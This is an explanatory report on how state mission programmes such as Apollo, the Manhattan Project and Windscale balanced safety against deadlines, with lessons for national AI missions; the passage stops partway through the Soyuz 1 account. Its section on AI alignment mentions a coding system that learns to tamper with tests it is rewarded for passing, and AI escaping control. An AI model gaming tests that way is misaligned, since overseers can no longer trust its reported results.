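# Safety and speed in mission-driven state technology programmes, from the atomic bomb and Apollo to national AI missions

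## What a mission-driven programme is, and how to tell whether it protects safety

A mission-driven programme is a technology effort that a state pays for and organises around one stated goal, usually with a deadline or a rival. The best-known examples are both American. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the Apollo programme first landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Britain and France built the supersonic airliner Concorde in a similar way, and the Soviet Union ran rival programmes to all three. Several governments now describe leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) as the same kind of goal.

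Mission-driven programmes can move fast because they put one goal above the others. This becomes a problem when someone finds a hazard and dealing with it would mean missing the deadline or embarrassing the country in front of its rival. How earlier programmes responded in those situations is the best available evidence on whether treating AI as a national mission tends to push safety aside or build it in.

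### The parts of a mission-driven programme

The economist Henry Ergas, in *Does Technology Policy Matter?* (1987), described missions as "big science deployed to meet big problems" and named concentration as their main feature. The government sets the goal centrally and states it clearly, usually as a complex system that one of its agencies needs. The money goes to a few technologies, mostly in aerospace, electronics and nuclear energy, and to the few firms large enough to take part. Ergas contrasted this with policy in Germany, Switzerland and Sweden, where governments mainly tried to spread technical skill throughout industry. Mission-oriented countries also tied technology to national sovereignty. In 1981 defence accounted for 54% of US government spending on research and development, compared with 9% in Germany.

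A mission-driven programme is defined by a single goal, state money, central direction, a deadline or rival, and prestige. When there is a rival, delay is a kind of defeat. Because prestige is at stake, any public postponement damages the standing of the politicians who announced the goal.

The classic programmes were very large. The US Congressional Research Service, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $22 billion over five fiscal years and of Apollo at $98 billion over fourteen, both in 2008 dollars. Each took about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in its peak year. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), a paper on how states might sprint for human-level AI, scaled that share to the US economy when it was written and got roughly $80 billion a year. By comparison, the Large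 Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build.

*Mission framing* means presenting a policy as a mission-driven programme, whether or not it has the money and organisation of one. Governments often use it without providing the budget. President Jimmy Carter called the effort to solve the 1970s energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", but federal energy research peaked at 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of Apollo's share. The energy effort also had several goals that sometimes conflicted. The difference between framing and a funded, organised programme matters for AI strategies such as the US Genesis Mission, because framing alone can put people under time pressure without giving them the money or authority to stop and fix problems.

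### The debate over missions

Economists have argued for decades about which problems suit a mission. Behind much of the argument is a question Richard Nelson raised in his book *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), which was why a country that could put people on the Moon could not give many of its citizens safety, health and good schools. John P. Nelson explains in *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* (2021), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that the book's answer was largely about knowledge. The people behind Apollo agreed on their goal, had a decent idea of how to reach it, and could easily see what worked, but none of this was true of urban poverty. Richard Nelson returned to this unevenness in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), noting that medicine has learned to prevent or cure many diseases while methods of teaching children have hardly advanced.

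Mariana Mazzucato's *Mission-oriented innovation policies* (2018) makes the best-known case for missions today. She grants that the old model was narrow, with a small group of experts setting the goal, one administration controlling the work and a handful of firms carrying it out. Her new missions, such as clearing plastic from the oceans, would involve many participants trying many solutions, some of which would fail. But like Apollo, each mission would have a specific target and a fixed time frame, so that everyone could tell whether it had succeeded.

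Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024), in *Seven Reasons Why Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies Seldom Work in Practice*, reply that Apollo-type goals were unusually well defined. Engineers could solve the technical problem, and the state could then end the programme. Homelessness has no such clear endpoint, and they describe an American mission to end it in which officials kept postponing and revising the targets. Their remaining objections concern self-interested officials, poor information, lobbying, weakened competition, firms that take risks at public expense, and the failure to consider what else the same money could have done.

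Henrekson and colleagues seem right about the finish line, and their point also applies to AI. Unlike landing a man on the Moon, leading the world in AI is not a goal a country can complete. A government that adopts it as a mission therefore takes on the rivalry and prestige of Apollo with no clear point at which the pressure will ease.

Hardly any of this debate concerns safety. Ergas judged missions by whether they met their technical goals, kept to their original time and cost, and succeeded in commercial markets. He mentioned the safety of nuclear plants once, as a cost that the state may have left to industry. Safety is not among Mazzucato's five criteria for choosing a mission, nor among the seven reasons her critics give. Some work covers related subjects. A literature review, *How has mission-oriented innovation policy addressed justice considerations?*, found that researchers on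 missions rarely engage with justice. *Responsible mission governance*, by Wiarda, Jansen and colleagues, proposes a framework for running missions responsibly.

One disagreement bears directly on safety. According to The Economist's *Fly me to the Moon*, Mazzucato argues that purpose and urgency pushed the agencies behind Apollo to innovate and communicate better. The British economist John Kay expects the reverse in his *Book Review* of her *Mission Economy*. He associates political direction of technology with "an absence of honest feedback" and the sidelining of sceptics, and he sees both in Britain's experience with Concorde. The two disagree about whether people tell their superiors bad news under *schedule pressure*. This is the pressure on staff and contractors to meet a date, and it makes it harder to stop to check or repair. Both argue from examples picked to suit their case. Accident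 inquiries and archives are better evidence because they can show who knew of a hazard, when they knew, and what they did about it.

### Four kinds of safety

"Safety" can refer to at least four groups of people, and a programme may protect one while endangering another.

Worker safety concerns those who build and test the technology, such as the Manhattan Project staff who handled uranium and plutonium under a radiation-protection service that the project set up for itself. Public safety concerns people outside the site, who may live downwind or downriver and never agreed to the risk. User safety concerns those who ride in the finished product or rely on it, such as an astronaut, an airline passenger, or a patient whose doctor consults an AI system. The safety of the world from the technology itself can be at stake even when everything works as designed, most clearly with an atomic bomb.

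Apollo's official goal covered the safety of its crew but of nobody else. The goal was to land Americans on the Moon and "return them safely to Earth", so the programme could not succeed unless the crew survived the mission (three astronauts nevertheless died in a fire during a ground test in 1967). The Congressional Research Service observes that the goals of both Apollo and the Manhattan Project involved little concern about environmental impact. Even if the Manhattan Project had never harmed a worker, it would still have produced a weapon able to destroy cities.

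Developing AI software seldom injures the developers, so most safety concerns are about users, the public and the wider world.

### AI alignment, AI safety and AI security

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train a modern system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs score well against some objective. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines two ways for this to go wrong. In goal misspecification, the objective is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wanted. For example, a coding system rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but leads to the wrong behaviour in new situations. A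 misaligned system may have no broken components and be very capable, but use that capability for the wrong purpose. The most extreme case is what the report calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

AI safety is the wider task of preventing harm that the AI system itself causes through misalignment or accident. AI security means protecting systems and data from theft, attack and hostile use. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether someone intends the harm, and gives an example from communications. Noise on a line can corrupt a message by accident. The sender can guard against this with a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes and compares. An attacker can change the message and attach a new checksum that matches, so guarding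 against attack takes a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may drive well but still be open to hackers, and a medical system may give biased advice even if no hacker can enter it.

Bengio and colleagues define safety more broadly, to include protection against malicious misuse. The narrower sense is more useful for judging missions, because a government with a rival will pay to guard its models against theft whether or not it cares about alignment. A large security budget is therefore no evidence of attention to safety. Safety and security can even conflict. Lin and colleagues point out that openness, which helps people find faults in a system, may also show attackers where to strike.

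### Five questions for judging a programme

*Subordinated safety* is safety work that gives way when it conflicts with the deadline or the goal. *Incorporated safety* means safety requirements that are among the programme's criteria for success and still apply when the deadline is at risk. The two look the same while a programme is on schedule, so the evidence that distinguishes them comes from moments when a repair, a test or a medical precaution would have delayed it by weeks.

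The literature on missions offers no test for distinguishing programmes that protect safety from those that don't. The five questions below are a provisional test devised for this report, and others might reasonably weight them differently.

1. Is safety part of the definition of success?
2. Did the programme fix its safety standard before the date came under threat?
3. Does someone outside the schedule chain hold stop authority?
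4. Is there money and time for delay?
5. Do people outside the programme receive reports of hazards?

A programme's definition of success determines whether it can succeed without being safe. Apollo's goal included returning the crew safely to Earth, so a mission that reached the Moon but lost its crew on the way home would have failed. A definition may cover some of the four kinds of safety but not others, so each needs to be checked separately.

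It matters when a limit was set, because people can meet any limit they are free to change. Dated documents usually show the timing. A late change can be made in good faith, since new measurements may show that the old limit was too strict. The important question is whether the stated reasons for the change concerned the hazard or the schedule.

*Stop authority* is the power to halt work on safety grounds without permission from those responsible for the schedule. Even a senior adviser does not have it if they can only recommend a halt. It is hard to tell whether a written power works in practice if nobody has used it, so the best evidence that it does is a case in which someone used it and kept their job.

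That power is of little use if a programme cannot accept the delay. The policy scholars David Hart and Richard Lester, quoted by a contributor to a Boston Review forum on missions, wrote that in the Manhattan Project and Apollo "cost was essentially no object". Those programmes could pay for almost any repair, but they were short of time, and extra money can speed up work only up to a point.

The Manhattan Project reported almost nothing to outsiders. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress who inquired about it from asking questions or visiting sites, and by early 1944 congressional leaders had given the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about what the money was for. According to Ergas, congressional scrutiny created strong pressure to end unsuccessful civilian projects like the abandoned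 American supersonic airliner, but had much less influence on defence. If so, a government that frames a technology as a matter of national security weakens congressional scrutiny of it from the start.

The five questions concern what happens to safety under pressure, which is only part of what determines harm. A programme with good answers to all five can still be unsafe, because scientists can fix a limit early, enforce it strictly and be wrong about what the human body tolerates. It is also possible for a programme to have five bad answers and hurt nobody.

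### Why the famous cases mislead

People remember disasters and triumphs, but rarely a programme that found a fault, finished months late and delivered something unremarkable that worked. Official records add to this bias. Governments open inquiries after disasters, so the most detailed records of schedule pressure come from programmes that had already gone wrong.

Suppose that twenty programmes all run under heavy schedule pressure and two of them have fatal accidents. The accident rate is one in ten, but without programmes that were not under pressure to compare it with, there is no way to tell whether pressure raised the risk. Anyone who reads only the two accident inquiries will find pressure in both and may conclude that it leads to disaster, because the inquiries leave out the eighteen programmes that had the same pressure and no fatal accident.

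Success, by contrast, can make a programme look safer than it is. Apollo flew eleven crewed missions without losing a crew in flight, but that record alone cannot rule out a danger of nearly one in four per flight. If each flight carried the same chance *p* of killing its crew, the chance of eleven safe returns was (1 − *p*)¹¹, which does not fall below 5% until *p* reaches about 24%. Engineers' tests and records of near misses (events that could have ended in disaster but did not) are much better evidence of the true risk than the number of successes.

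Some missions are forgotten, including one for AI. Levin and Maas describe the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing what researchers would now call artificial general intelligence. DARPA had misjudged how ready the science was. The initiative produced no achievement comparable to the bomb or the Moon landing and no accident for an inquiry to investigate, so comparisons that begin with the famous programmes will miss it and others like it.

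## The Apollo 1 fire: what the inquiries found

Apollo's goal was to bring its crews home from the Moon alive. The first astronauts to die in the programme were killed in a ground test on 27 January 1967, when fire broke out in their capsule during a launch rehearsal at Kennedy Space Center in Florida. They were Virgil "Gus" Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee. NASA, the US space agency, set up an inquiry that day, and a Senate committee later held its own. Both had to explain why none of the hundreds of trained people involved had classed the test as dangerous, even though the three men were sealed in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material.

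### The rehearsal and the fire

The three men were due to make the first crewed Apollo flight on 21 February. Their capsule, the command module, was built by the contractor North American Aviation and stood on top of an unfuelled rocket. The exercise was a "plugs-out" test, in which engineers disconnect the spacecraft from ground power and simulate a countdown and launch. Such tests had been routine since Mercury, NASA's first crewed programme, according to Scientific American's *Apollo 1*.

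NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* (1967), named after the flight's official number, gives a timeline. The crew entered the capsule at 1 p.m. At about 2:45 technicians fitted the hatch and began filling the cabin with pure oxygen, until the pressure reached 16.7 pounds per square inch (psi), 2 psi above the air outside. *The Apollo 1 Fire* (Campbell, 2017) explains that the extra pressure allowed them to check the capsule for leaks. Communications kept failing, and at 6:20 p.m. controllers stopped the countdown with ten minutes left before the simulated launch. At 6:30:55 instruments recorded a brief disturbance in the cabin's electrical supply. About ten seconds later an astronaut reported a fire.

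The fire started low on the left side of the cabin, near the unit that supplied the crew's oxygen and cooling. Flames ran up the wall along nylon netting and Velcro and spread across the ceiling. The heated gas raised the pressure in the sealed cabin until the floor tore open about 15 seconds after the first report of fire.

The crew could not get out. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Even in normal conditions, it took at least 90 seconds to remove. White's job in an emergency was to unlatch it while still strapped in. Witnesses watching on television saw what looked like him reaching for the handle, and rescuers found his harness still buckled.

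Fire burst through the torn floor onto the launch tower, and the workers nearby fled because they thought the capsule was exploding, but they soon came back. The smoke was so thick that they worked by touch, and their gas masks, designed for toxic fumes, were little use against it. Five men took turns at the three hatches and opened them after about five minutes. The astronauts had died of asphyxia from toxic gases. Doctors later estimated that they had lost consciousness within 15 to 30 seconds of the first spacesuit burning through, and that nobody could have revived them after about four more minutes. The first firefighters arrived about nine minutes after the alarm and the first doctors after about twelve.

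### Why oxygen was more dangerous on the launch pad

Air at sea level has a pressure of 14.7 psi, of which oxygen accounts for 3.1 psi. Most of the rest is nitrogen, which absorbs heat from a flame without feeding it. In flight, an Apollo cabin contained pure oxygen at 5 psi. During the rehearsal, the Apollo 1 cabin contained pure oxygen at 16.7 psi, more than three times as much oxygen as in flight and five times as much as in air.

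Huggett (1969), in *Combustion Processes in the Aerospace Environment*, found that flame speed depended mainly on the surrounding gas's pressure, *P*, and its heat capacity per unit of oxygen, *C*, which measures how much heat the gas can absorb. He combined these into a rough index of fire hazard, *C*/√*P*, in which a lower number means more danger.

| Atmosphere | Index | Huggett's rating |
|---|---|---|
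| Air at 14.7 psi | 33.3 | Moderate |
| 60% oxygen, 40% nitrogen at 16.5 psi | 11.0 | High |
| Pure oxygen at 5 psi (flight) | 8.3 | Extreme |
| Pure oxygen at 16.5 psi (launch pad) | 6.6 | Extreme |

The atmosphere used in flight was therefore already very dangerous. Huggett describes a fire in a test chamber that held oxygen at 5 psi. A spark from a light fitting ignited its plastic housing, and a man tried to smother the fire with a towel, which burst into flames. He then tried an asbestos fire blanket, but its coating burned too. Then he noticed that the skin of his palm was on fire. The people in the chamber survived with bad burns.

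The index covers how easily a fire starts and how fast it spreads, but leaves out two other effects of higher pressure. The extra oxygen allows more material to burn, and heating raises the pressure by more when it starts high. Engineers had designed the cabin to withstand a difference of 12.9 psi between inside and outside. In space, a fire that doubled the cabin pressure would have raised it from 5 to 10 psi against a vacuum, within that limit. On the pad, the same doubling would have raised it from 16.7 to 33.4 psi against 14.7 outside, a difference of nearly 19 psi. Huggett estimated that the Apollo fire had consumed only about a pound of material, and less than a tenth of the oxygen, when the cabin burst.

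### What the Review Board found

Six of the Review Board's eight members worked for NASA. The others were an Air Force safety officer and an explosives expert from the Bureau of Mines. George Jeffs, North American's chief Apollo engineer, attended several meetings until someone told him he was no longer a member, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site. The Board's instructions barred it from releasing its final report without the approval of NASA's head, James Webb.

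About 1,500 people supported the inquiry, and its 21 panels covered subjects from wiring to medical evidence. Technicians took the burnt capsule apart piece by piece and dismantled a nearly identical one for comparison. Engineers set fire to a full-scale mock-up that had the same materials in the same places, and the pressure inside it rose much as it had in the accident.

The Board never established what ignited the fire. It thought the most likely cause was an electric arc near the floor, where power cables passed close to the oxygen and cooling equipment. The cables had Teflon insulation, which resists fire but wears through easily. Investigators also found many examples of poor wiring and a wrench socket that someone had left in the capsule. The cooling pipes carried a liquid that could conduct electricity and left a combustible residue when it leaked. The Board found no good evidence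 that coolant started the fire, but it listed the vulnerable pipes among six conditions that led to the disaster. The others were the sealed cabin of pressurised oxygen, the combustible material spread through it, the vulnerable wiring, and the inadequate provisions for escape and for rescue.

Several of these conditions stemmed from a mistake in classification. NASA routinely classed a test as hazardous if it involved fuel, explosives, high-pressure tanks, extremely cold liquids or an altitude chamber. The plugs-out test involved none of these, so no fire or medical team stood by and nobody had written a procedure for a cabin fire. NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* states that adequate precautions were "neither established nor observed". The crew had also assumed that the test was not hazardous. In September 1966 they asked to practise an emergency exit at the end of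 it, because the next test would use a fuelled rocket and so counted as hazardous.

Past success had made the danger harder to see. The same capsule had already spent more than six hours in high-pressure oxygen, over four periods in an altitude chamber, without a fire. Webb recalled that a light bulb had once shattered in pure oxygen, exposing its glowing filament, and nothing had caught fire. That incident helped reassure people at NASA, who could have treated it as a near miss. The Board concluded that the Apollo team, absorbed in the hard problems of space travel, had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety".

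### The Senate inquiry and the Phillips review

In *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences judged the Board objective, citing its criticism of NASA's management. That criticism is reasonable evidence of honesty. But the NASA employees on the Board could more easily criticise wiring and procedures than the Moon-landing date their leaders were working to, and none of the Board's eleven findings mentions that date.

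The senators found "no adequate explanation" for the failure to recognise the hazard. NASA's only explanation was that a fire needs fuel, oxygen and an ignition source, and that its officials believed they had removed every ignition source. That belief also influenced their decision not to install a fire-extinguishing system or a quick-opening hatch. They also feared that such a hatch might open by accident in space. Yet NASA had paid for research on fires in oxygen-rich cabins, published in 1964. The committee concluded that years of success with pure oxygen had led to "overconfidence and complacency".

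The senators were angrier about the *Phillips Report* (Phillips, 1965), which they had not seen. In late 1965 George Mueller, NASA's head of crewed spaceflight, had asked the Apollo programme director, General Samuel Phillips, to find out why North American was late and over budget. Phillips described continual delays, rising costs and poor workmanship. Government inspectors were catching many defects that the company's own inspectors had missed, and hardware was leaving the factory with thousands of hours of work still to do. Mueller wrote to the company's president, J. Leland Atwood, that he had "absolutely no confidence" it would meet its future commitments.

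The review's purpose was to get Apollo back on schedule and within budget. Its five teams examined planning, contracts, engineering, manufacturing, and reliability and quality, but none had the specific job of examining crew safety. The review could still be read as a warning about safety, since it found bad workmanship in the factory where Grissom's capsule was then being built.

Congress did not hear about the Phillips review until after the fire. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about a Phillips report in February 1967, one NASA official replied, "I know of no unusual General Phillips report." In April, Atwood told a House subcommittee that Phillips had not given his company a copy of any report. By May, after the document's existence had been established, NASA officials were calling the review "an extraordinary effort" and Atwood was describing how seriously his company had taken it.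 Some witnesses argued that Phillips had produced only notes, but Mondale pointed out that the text described the document as a report at least ten times. He accused NASA of "swamping Congress with engineering details" while withholding what it needed to know about policy and management.

NASA testified that the problems Phillips found had not led to the fire. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, Phillips's report had little direct bearing on the disaster but proved that NASA had failed to keep Congress fully informed. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy did not allege a causal connection, but they noted that nobody had found the exact source of ignition and that some of Phillips's conclusions resembled the Board's. They also worried that without the fire, Congress might never have learned of the programme's serious management problems.

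### Did the deadline cause the fire?

In 1961 President John F. Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing before the end of the decade. After the fire, the book *Murder on Pad 34* accused NASA of putting speed above safety. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, disagrees, saying there was plenty of evidence that "meeting schedules was not the whole story".

The programme was hurried, but its unfinished paperwork does not show that the hurry led to the fire. When North American delivered the capsule in August 1966, it had not carried out 113 significant engineering orders, and another 623 followed. On the day of the fire, managers started the test without signing the list of conditions they were supposed to meet first. They had issued 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure the evening before, and four more pages appeared after the test had begun. The Board found that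 these revisions did not contribute to the accident.

NASA had also received warnings. Campbell counts four earlier fires in crewed Air Force and Navy chamber tests, and three more in uncrewed tests of Apollo equipment during the two years before the accident. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, about fire on the ground. Shea replied in December, enclosing comments from his staff and a programme for controlling materials. Three weeks before the fire NASA's medical director for crewed flight, Charles Berry, complained that hazardous materials were harder to remove from Apollo than from earlier spacecraft.

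The most direct evidence of a link to the schedule comes from Webb. In November 1967 he told the Senate committee that the redesigned capsule incorporated both lessons from the fire and knowledge that NASA already had but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the removal of combustible material as an example but did not say which group it belonged to, so he did not quite admit that the schedule had kept flammable material in Grissom's cabin. But his testimony fits other accounts. Popular Science's *Why Did NASA Still Use Pure Oxygen After the Apollo 1 Fire?* describes changes that North American made to reduce fire hazards in Block II, the version of the spacecraft built to go to the Moon, but not in Block I, the earlier version in which Grissom's crew died. According to Discover's *Why Apollo Had a Flammable Pure Oxygen Environment*, it was too late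 to change Block I because the spacecraft was already well on its way to the launch pad.

The deadline does little to explain why NASA used pure oxygen, however. NASA had already chosen it for Mercury, whose first crewed flight came before Kennedy set the goal. Pure oxygen allowed a cabin pressure of 5 psi, so the cabin could have much lighter walls than one at normal air pressure and would leak less. A single gas also needed simpler equipment. When Shea and his colleagues reconsidered the choice in March 1965, they decided that pure oxygen was also safer overall, but most of the studies they relied on concerned fire in space.

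Schedule pressure does not explain the lack of a fire crew either, because having firefighters and a doctor at the pad would have taken almost no time. Frank Borman, the astronaut on the Review Board, said he would have entered the capsule that day without concern. He told Congress that crews had the right to refuse, but "none of us gave any serious consideration to a fire in the spacecraft". Time's *Space Blind Spot* quotes a senior NASA engineer who said much the same. It also quotes Atwood, who said that danger in a pad test without fuel would have been "a little bit beyond my comprehension".

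When people at NASA did recognise a fault, they often stopped to fix it. In the autumn of 1966 they interrupted tests of the same capsule to replace a failed electrical part and redesign an oxygen regulator, and they twice sent its environmental control unit back to the factory. NASA had once scheduled the flight for October 1966, so these repairs added to an already embarrassing delay.

The programme's staff may have overlooked less about the fire hazard than the witnesses remembered. Campbell found no published studies of fire in pure oxygen above atmospheric pressure. But the notes to *Chariots for Apollo* list an internal memo from August 1966, five months before the accident, comparing the fire hazard of nearly pure oxygen at 21 psi and at 14.7 psi. Someone in the programme had therefore considered a question very close to the one the accident raised.

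The schedule was probably one reason flammable materials stayed in the nearly finished capsule, since replacing them would have taken months. It had much less influence on the choice of oxygen or the absence of rescue teams.

An inquiry can prove who knew of a hazard more easily than it can prove motive. The best proof of motive would be a document from before the accident showing that someone recognised the hazard, identified a remedy and rejected it because of the date. Neither inquiry published such a document about the danger of the pad test. Later testimony is weaker evidence, because witnesses had reasons to prefer "oversight", Borman's word, to negligence. (The astronauts' widows sued North American and settled for $650,000 in 1972.) Even an honest witness may not know whether the schedule played a part, because busy people have less time to look for new hazards, and someone who never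 thought of a fire cannot say whether they would have done so with another month.

From 1965 Thomas Baron, a North American inspector at Kennedy Space Center, collected complaints about bad installations, contamination and broken safety rules, and passed them to his superiors and later to reporters. The company dismissed him three weeks before the fire. Much of his material was gossip and he documented little of it, but some company officials later testified that about half of his charges were well founded.

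### The repair and its price

After the fire, NASA began classing every test in pure oxygen as hazardous. North American designed a single hatch that opened outwards in less than five seconds, as Atwood explained in the hearing published as the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo Accident* (1967). Metal covers protected the wiring, and fire-resistant materials replaced many flammable ones. The Senate committee considered the most important improvement to be strict control over how much combustible material was used and where it was placed. Before the fire, engineers had mostly tested materials one at a time, without asking how a fire might spread between them in a finished cabin.

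The oxygen was harder to deal with. NASA could not switch to ordinary air in flight, because the walls of the spacecraft were too light to hold it at normal pressure. A mixture of gases could also give the crew decompression sickness, or "the bends", if the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The fire danger was greatest on the pad, so NASA changed the atmosphere there. Engineers ran more than 140 fire tests in full-scale models between October 1967 and February 1968, and in March NASA announced that it would fill the cabin with 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen before launch. Astronauts still breathed pure oxygen in their suits, and pure oxygen at 5 psi gradually replaced the mixture in orbit. According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, Maxime Faget, NASA's director of engineering in Houston, noted that the new mixture also had the advantage of requiring no structural changes. The mixture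 was still a high hazard on Huggett's index, so it was safe enough only in combination with the new materials.

The first crewed flight, Apollo 7, took place in October 1968, about 20 months late. NASA had at first expected a delay of about a year, but the redesign turned out to be a much larger job. Its cost estimate for the whole programme rose by about 2%, from $22.718 billion to $23.190 billion, mostly because of the longer schedule. The delay also gave other parts of Apollo time to catch up, including the lunar module (the craft that would land on the Moon) and the Saturn V rocket. When several components of a programme are late, pausing one can delay the whole programme by less than the length of the pause.

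The Senate committee approved of the delay but defended the deadline. Its members called the target date essential to good management and said it would be "regrettable" if the landing slipped into the 1970s, but they also wrote that safety must come first "even at the expense of target dates". Brooke and Percy thought this position was too easy to misunderstand. They called the goal "more incentive than directive" and wrote that postponing the landing for safety would not be a disaster.

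### A safety panel without stop authority

In 1967 Congress ordered NASA to appoint an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. The law, as NASA quotes it, required the panel to review safety studies and operations plans "that are referred to it" and to advise NASA's head on safety standards and the hazards of proposed operations. The panel could view the programme from outside, but it depended on others to refer material to it and could not halt a launch. NASA also set up a flight safety office separate from the managers who ran the flights. The Senate committee described that office's job as reviewing the programme and did not mention any power to stop the programme.

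NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)* describes the panel as independent and says Congress later required it to report annually to both Congress and NASA's head. That requirement followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The panel's members resigned after the loss because investigators had judged the panel ineffective, according to Flight International.

The changes after the fire improved the answers to some of the five questions much more than others.

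| Question | Before the fire | After the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Is safety part of success? | Yes for crews in flight, but ground tests got less attention. | The goal was the same, and senators put safety ahead of the date. |
| Did the standard come before the pressure? | NASA had no rule for where to place combustible material, and its list of hazardous tests had a gap. | NASA set stricter rules and tested them with real fires. |
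| Does an outsider have stop authority? | Crews could refuse to enter, but saw no reason to. | New safety bodies could review and advise. |
| Is there money and time for delay? | There was money, but little time to rebuild a nearly finished capsule. | NASA accepted a delay of about 20 months. |
| Do outsiders hear about hazards? | Congress did not see the Phillips review. | Congress demanded more information, though Mondale saw no sign that NASA would change. |

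Independent authority over safety improved least. Most of the new caution depended on managers who remembered the fire but still had to reach the Moon by the end of 1969.

### Apollo 8 and the return of the deadline

In November 1967 NASA published a careful plan for the remaining flights. The Saturn V would fly three times without a crew. The first crew to ride it would test the capsule and the lunar module together, and crews would practise on four more flights before attempting a Moon landing. NASA also said in the plan that it would look for every opportunity to go faster.

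The second uncrewed Saturn V flight, in April 1968, suffered violent vibrations and engine failures. NASA nevertheless cancelled the third uncrewed flight and used that rocket to carry a crew. The lunar module was late, so managers decided to send the capsule to the Moon without it. Apollo 8 left on 21 December 1968 and orbited the Moon ten times. Without a lunar module, the crew had no second large engine, so they could not have come home if the main engine had failed to restart in lunar orbit.

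The deadline and Soviet competition were both reasons to go. Waiting for the lunar module would have used up months of the time left before 1970, and in September an uncrewed Soviet spacecraft had flown around the Moon and back.

Even so, this decision differed in kind from the decision to run the plugs-out test. Managers knew the main dangers and discussed them. Engineers had traced the Saturn V's faults and tested the repairs on the ground, and NASA gave final approval only after Apollo 7 had flown successfully. The commander, Borman, had spent months investigating the fire and knew better than almost anyone what NASA could overlook.

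NASA seems to have kept its habit of looking for hazards, but it was less willing to wait. It landed on the Moon in July 1969, using a rocket three places earlier in the sequence than the one in its 1967 plan.

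## Later inquiries: Windscale, Soyuz 1, Challenger and Columbia

NASA's deadline explained only part of the Apollo 1 fire, and one accident cannot show whether its causes were typical. They can be compared with the findings of inquiries into four other disasters in state technology programmes: the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale in England, the crash of the Soviet spacecraft Soyuz 1 in 1967, and the losses of the American space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

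All four programmes were under time pressure, but people knew more about the dangers beforehand in some than in others. For years, engineers had seen repeated cases of the faults that later destroyed the two shuttles. The designers of Soyuz 1 knew it had many problems, but none of them suspected the part whose failure killed its pilot. About ten years before the Windscale fire, a physicist calculated the consequences of such a fire, and his warning led to a safeguard that limited the damage.

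### Windscale and its chimney filters

Windscale had two reactors, called piles, that made plutonium for British atomic bombs. Fans cooled each pile by blowing air through its graphite core and out of a tall chimney. By 1957 Britain was trying to perfect a hydrogen bomb before an international ban could end testing, and the piles were also making tritium for the bomb.

Staff had worked under time pressure from the start. Lowry (2017) recounts that in 1950 managers decided to trim metal from the fins of the fuel cartridges to make the first pile more reactive. The schedule did not allow staff to send the cartridges back to the factory, so they trimmed them on site.

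The fire began during a Wigner release, a routine operation in which staff heated the graphite to free energy that radiation had stored in it. Operators started the release on 7 October 1957 and heated the core again the next day. On 10 October they found fuel burning.

The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, appointed a committee of inquiry under William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's bomb. Hansard (1957) records that the other members were the deputy director of the Authority's own research laboratory and two professors from its panel of consultants. They sat for nine days and interviewed 37 people, according to *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. They concluded that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too fast, with poor instruments and no detailed written procedure. They were asked to explain the fire and the response to it, so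 they had no reason to ask whether the government was demanding too much bomb material. That criticism comes mainly from later historians. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published only an edited account, and the full report stayed secret until 1988.

Nuclear Engineering International reports that Terence Price, a new recruit to the Harwell research laboratory in 1947, calculated what would happen if a pile caught fire and its cooling air carried radioactivity up the chimney. Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee, told him not to be silly, because two tons of air went up the chimney every second and nobody could filter that. Price told a senior colleague, and his fears reached Harwell's director, Sir John Cockcroft, who returned from a trip to the United States convinced that the piles needed filters. By then construction of the chimneys was well advanced, so builders had to put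 the filters at the top. Engineers called them "Cockcroft's follies", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025).

According to Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl*, the filters caught roughly 90% of the escaping radioactive material. They were much less effective against iodine vapour, which contaminated milk on nearby farms. Even so, the hurried weapons programme at Windscale accepted an expensive safety measure, because a junior physicist could go past the design committee to someone with the standing to overrule it. If he had needed Owen's approval, the chimneys would probably have had no filters.

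### Soyuz 1: what the records support

Vladimir Komarov, the pilot of Soyuz 1, was the first person to die during a space flight. The best-known stories about his death are unreliable. In the 1970s and 1980s many Soviet citizens heard that he had screamed over the radio as he fell and cursed the officials who had sent him, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*. A 2011 edition of *Starman*, by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, retold the story and added to it. According to IFLScience's *The Man Who Fell From Space*, the book describes an inspection by the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin and senior technicians that found 203 structural problems, and a ten-page memo that nobody dared take to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Komarov supposedly flew to save Gagarin, his backup.

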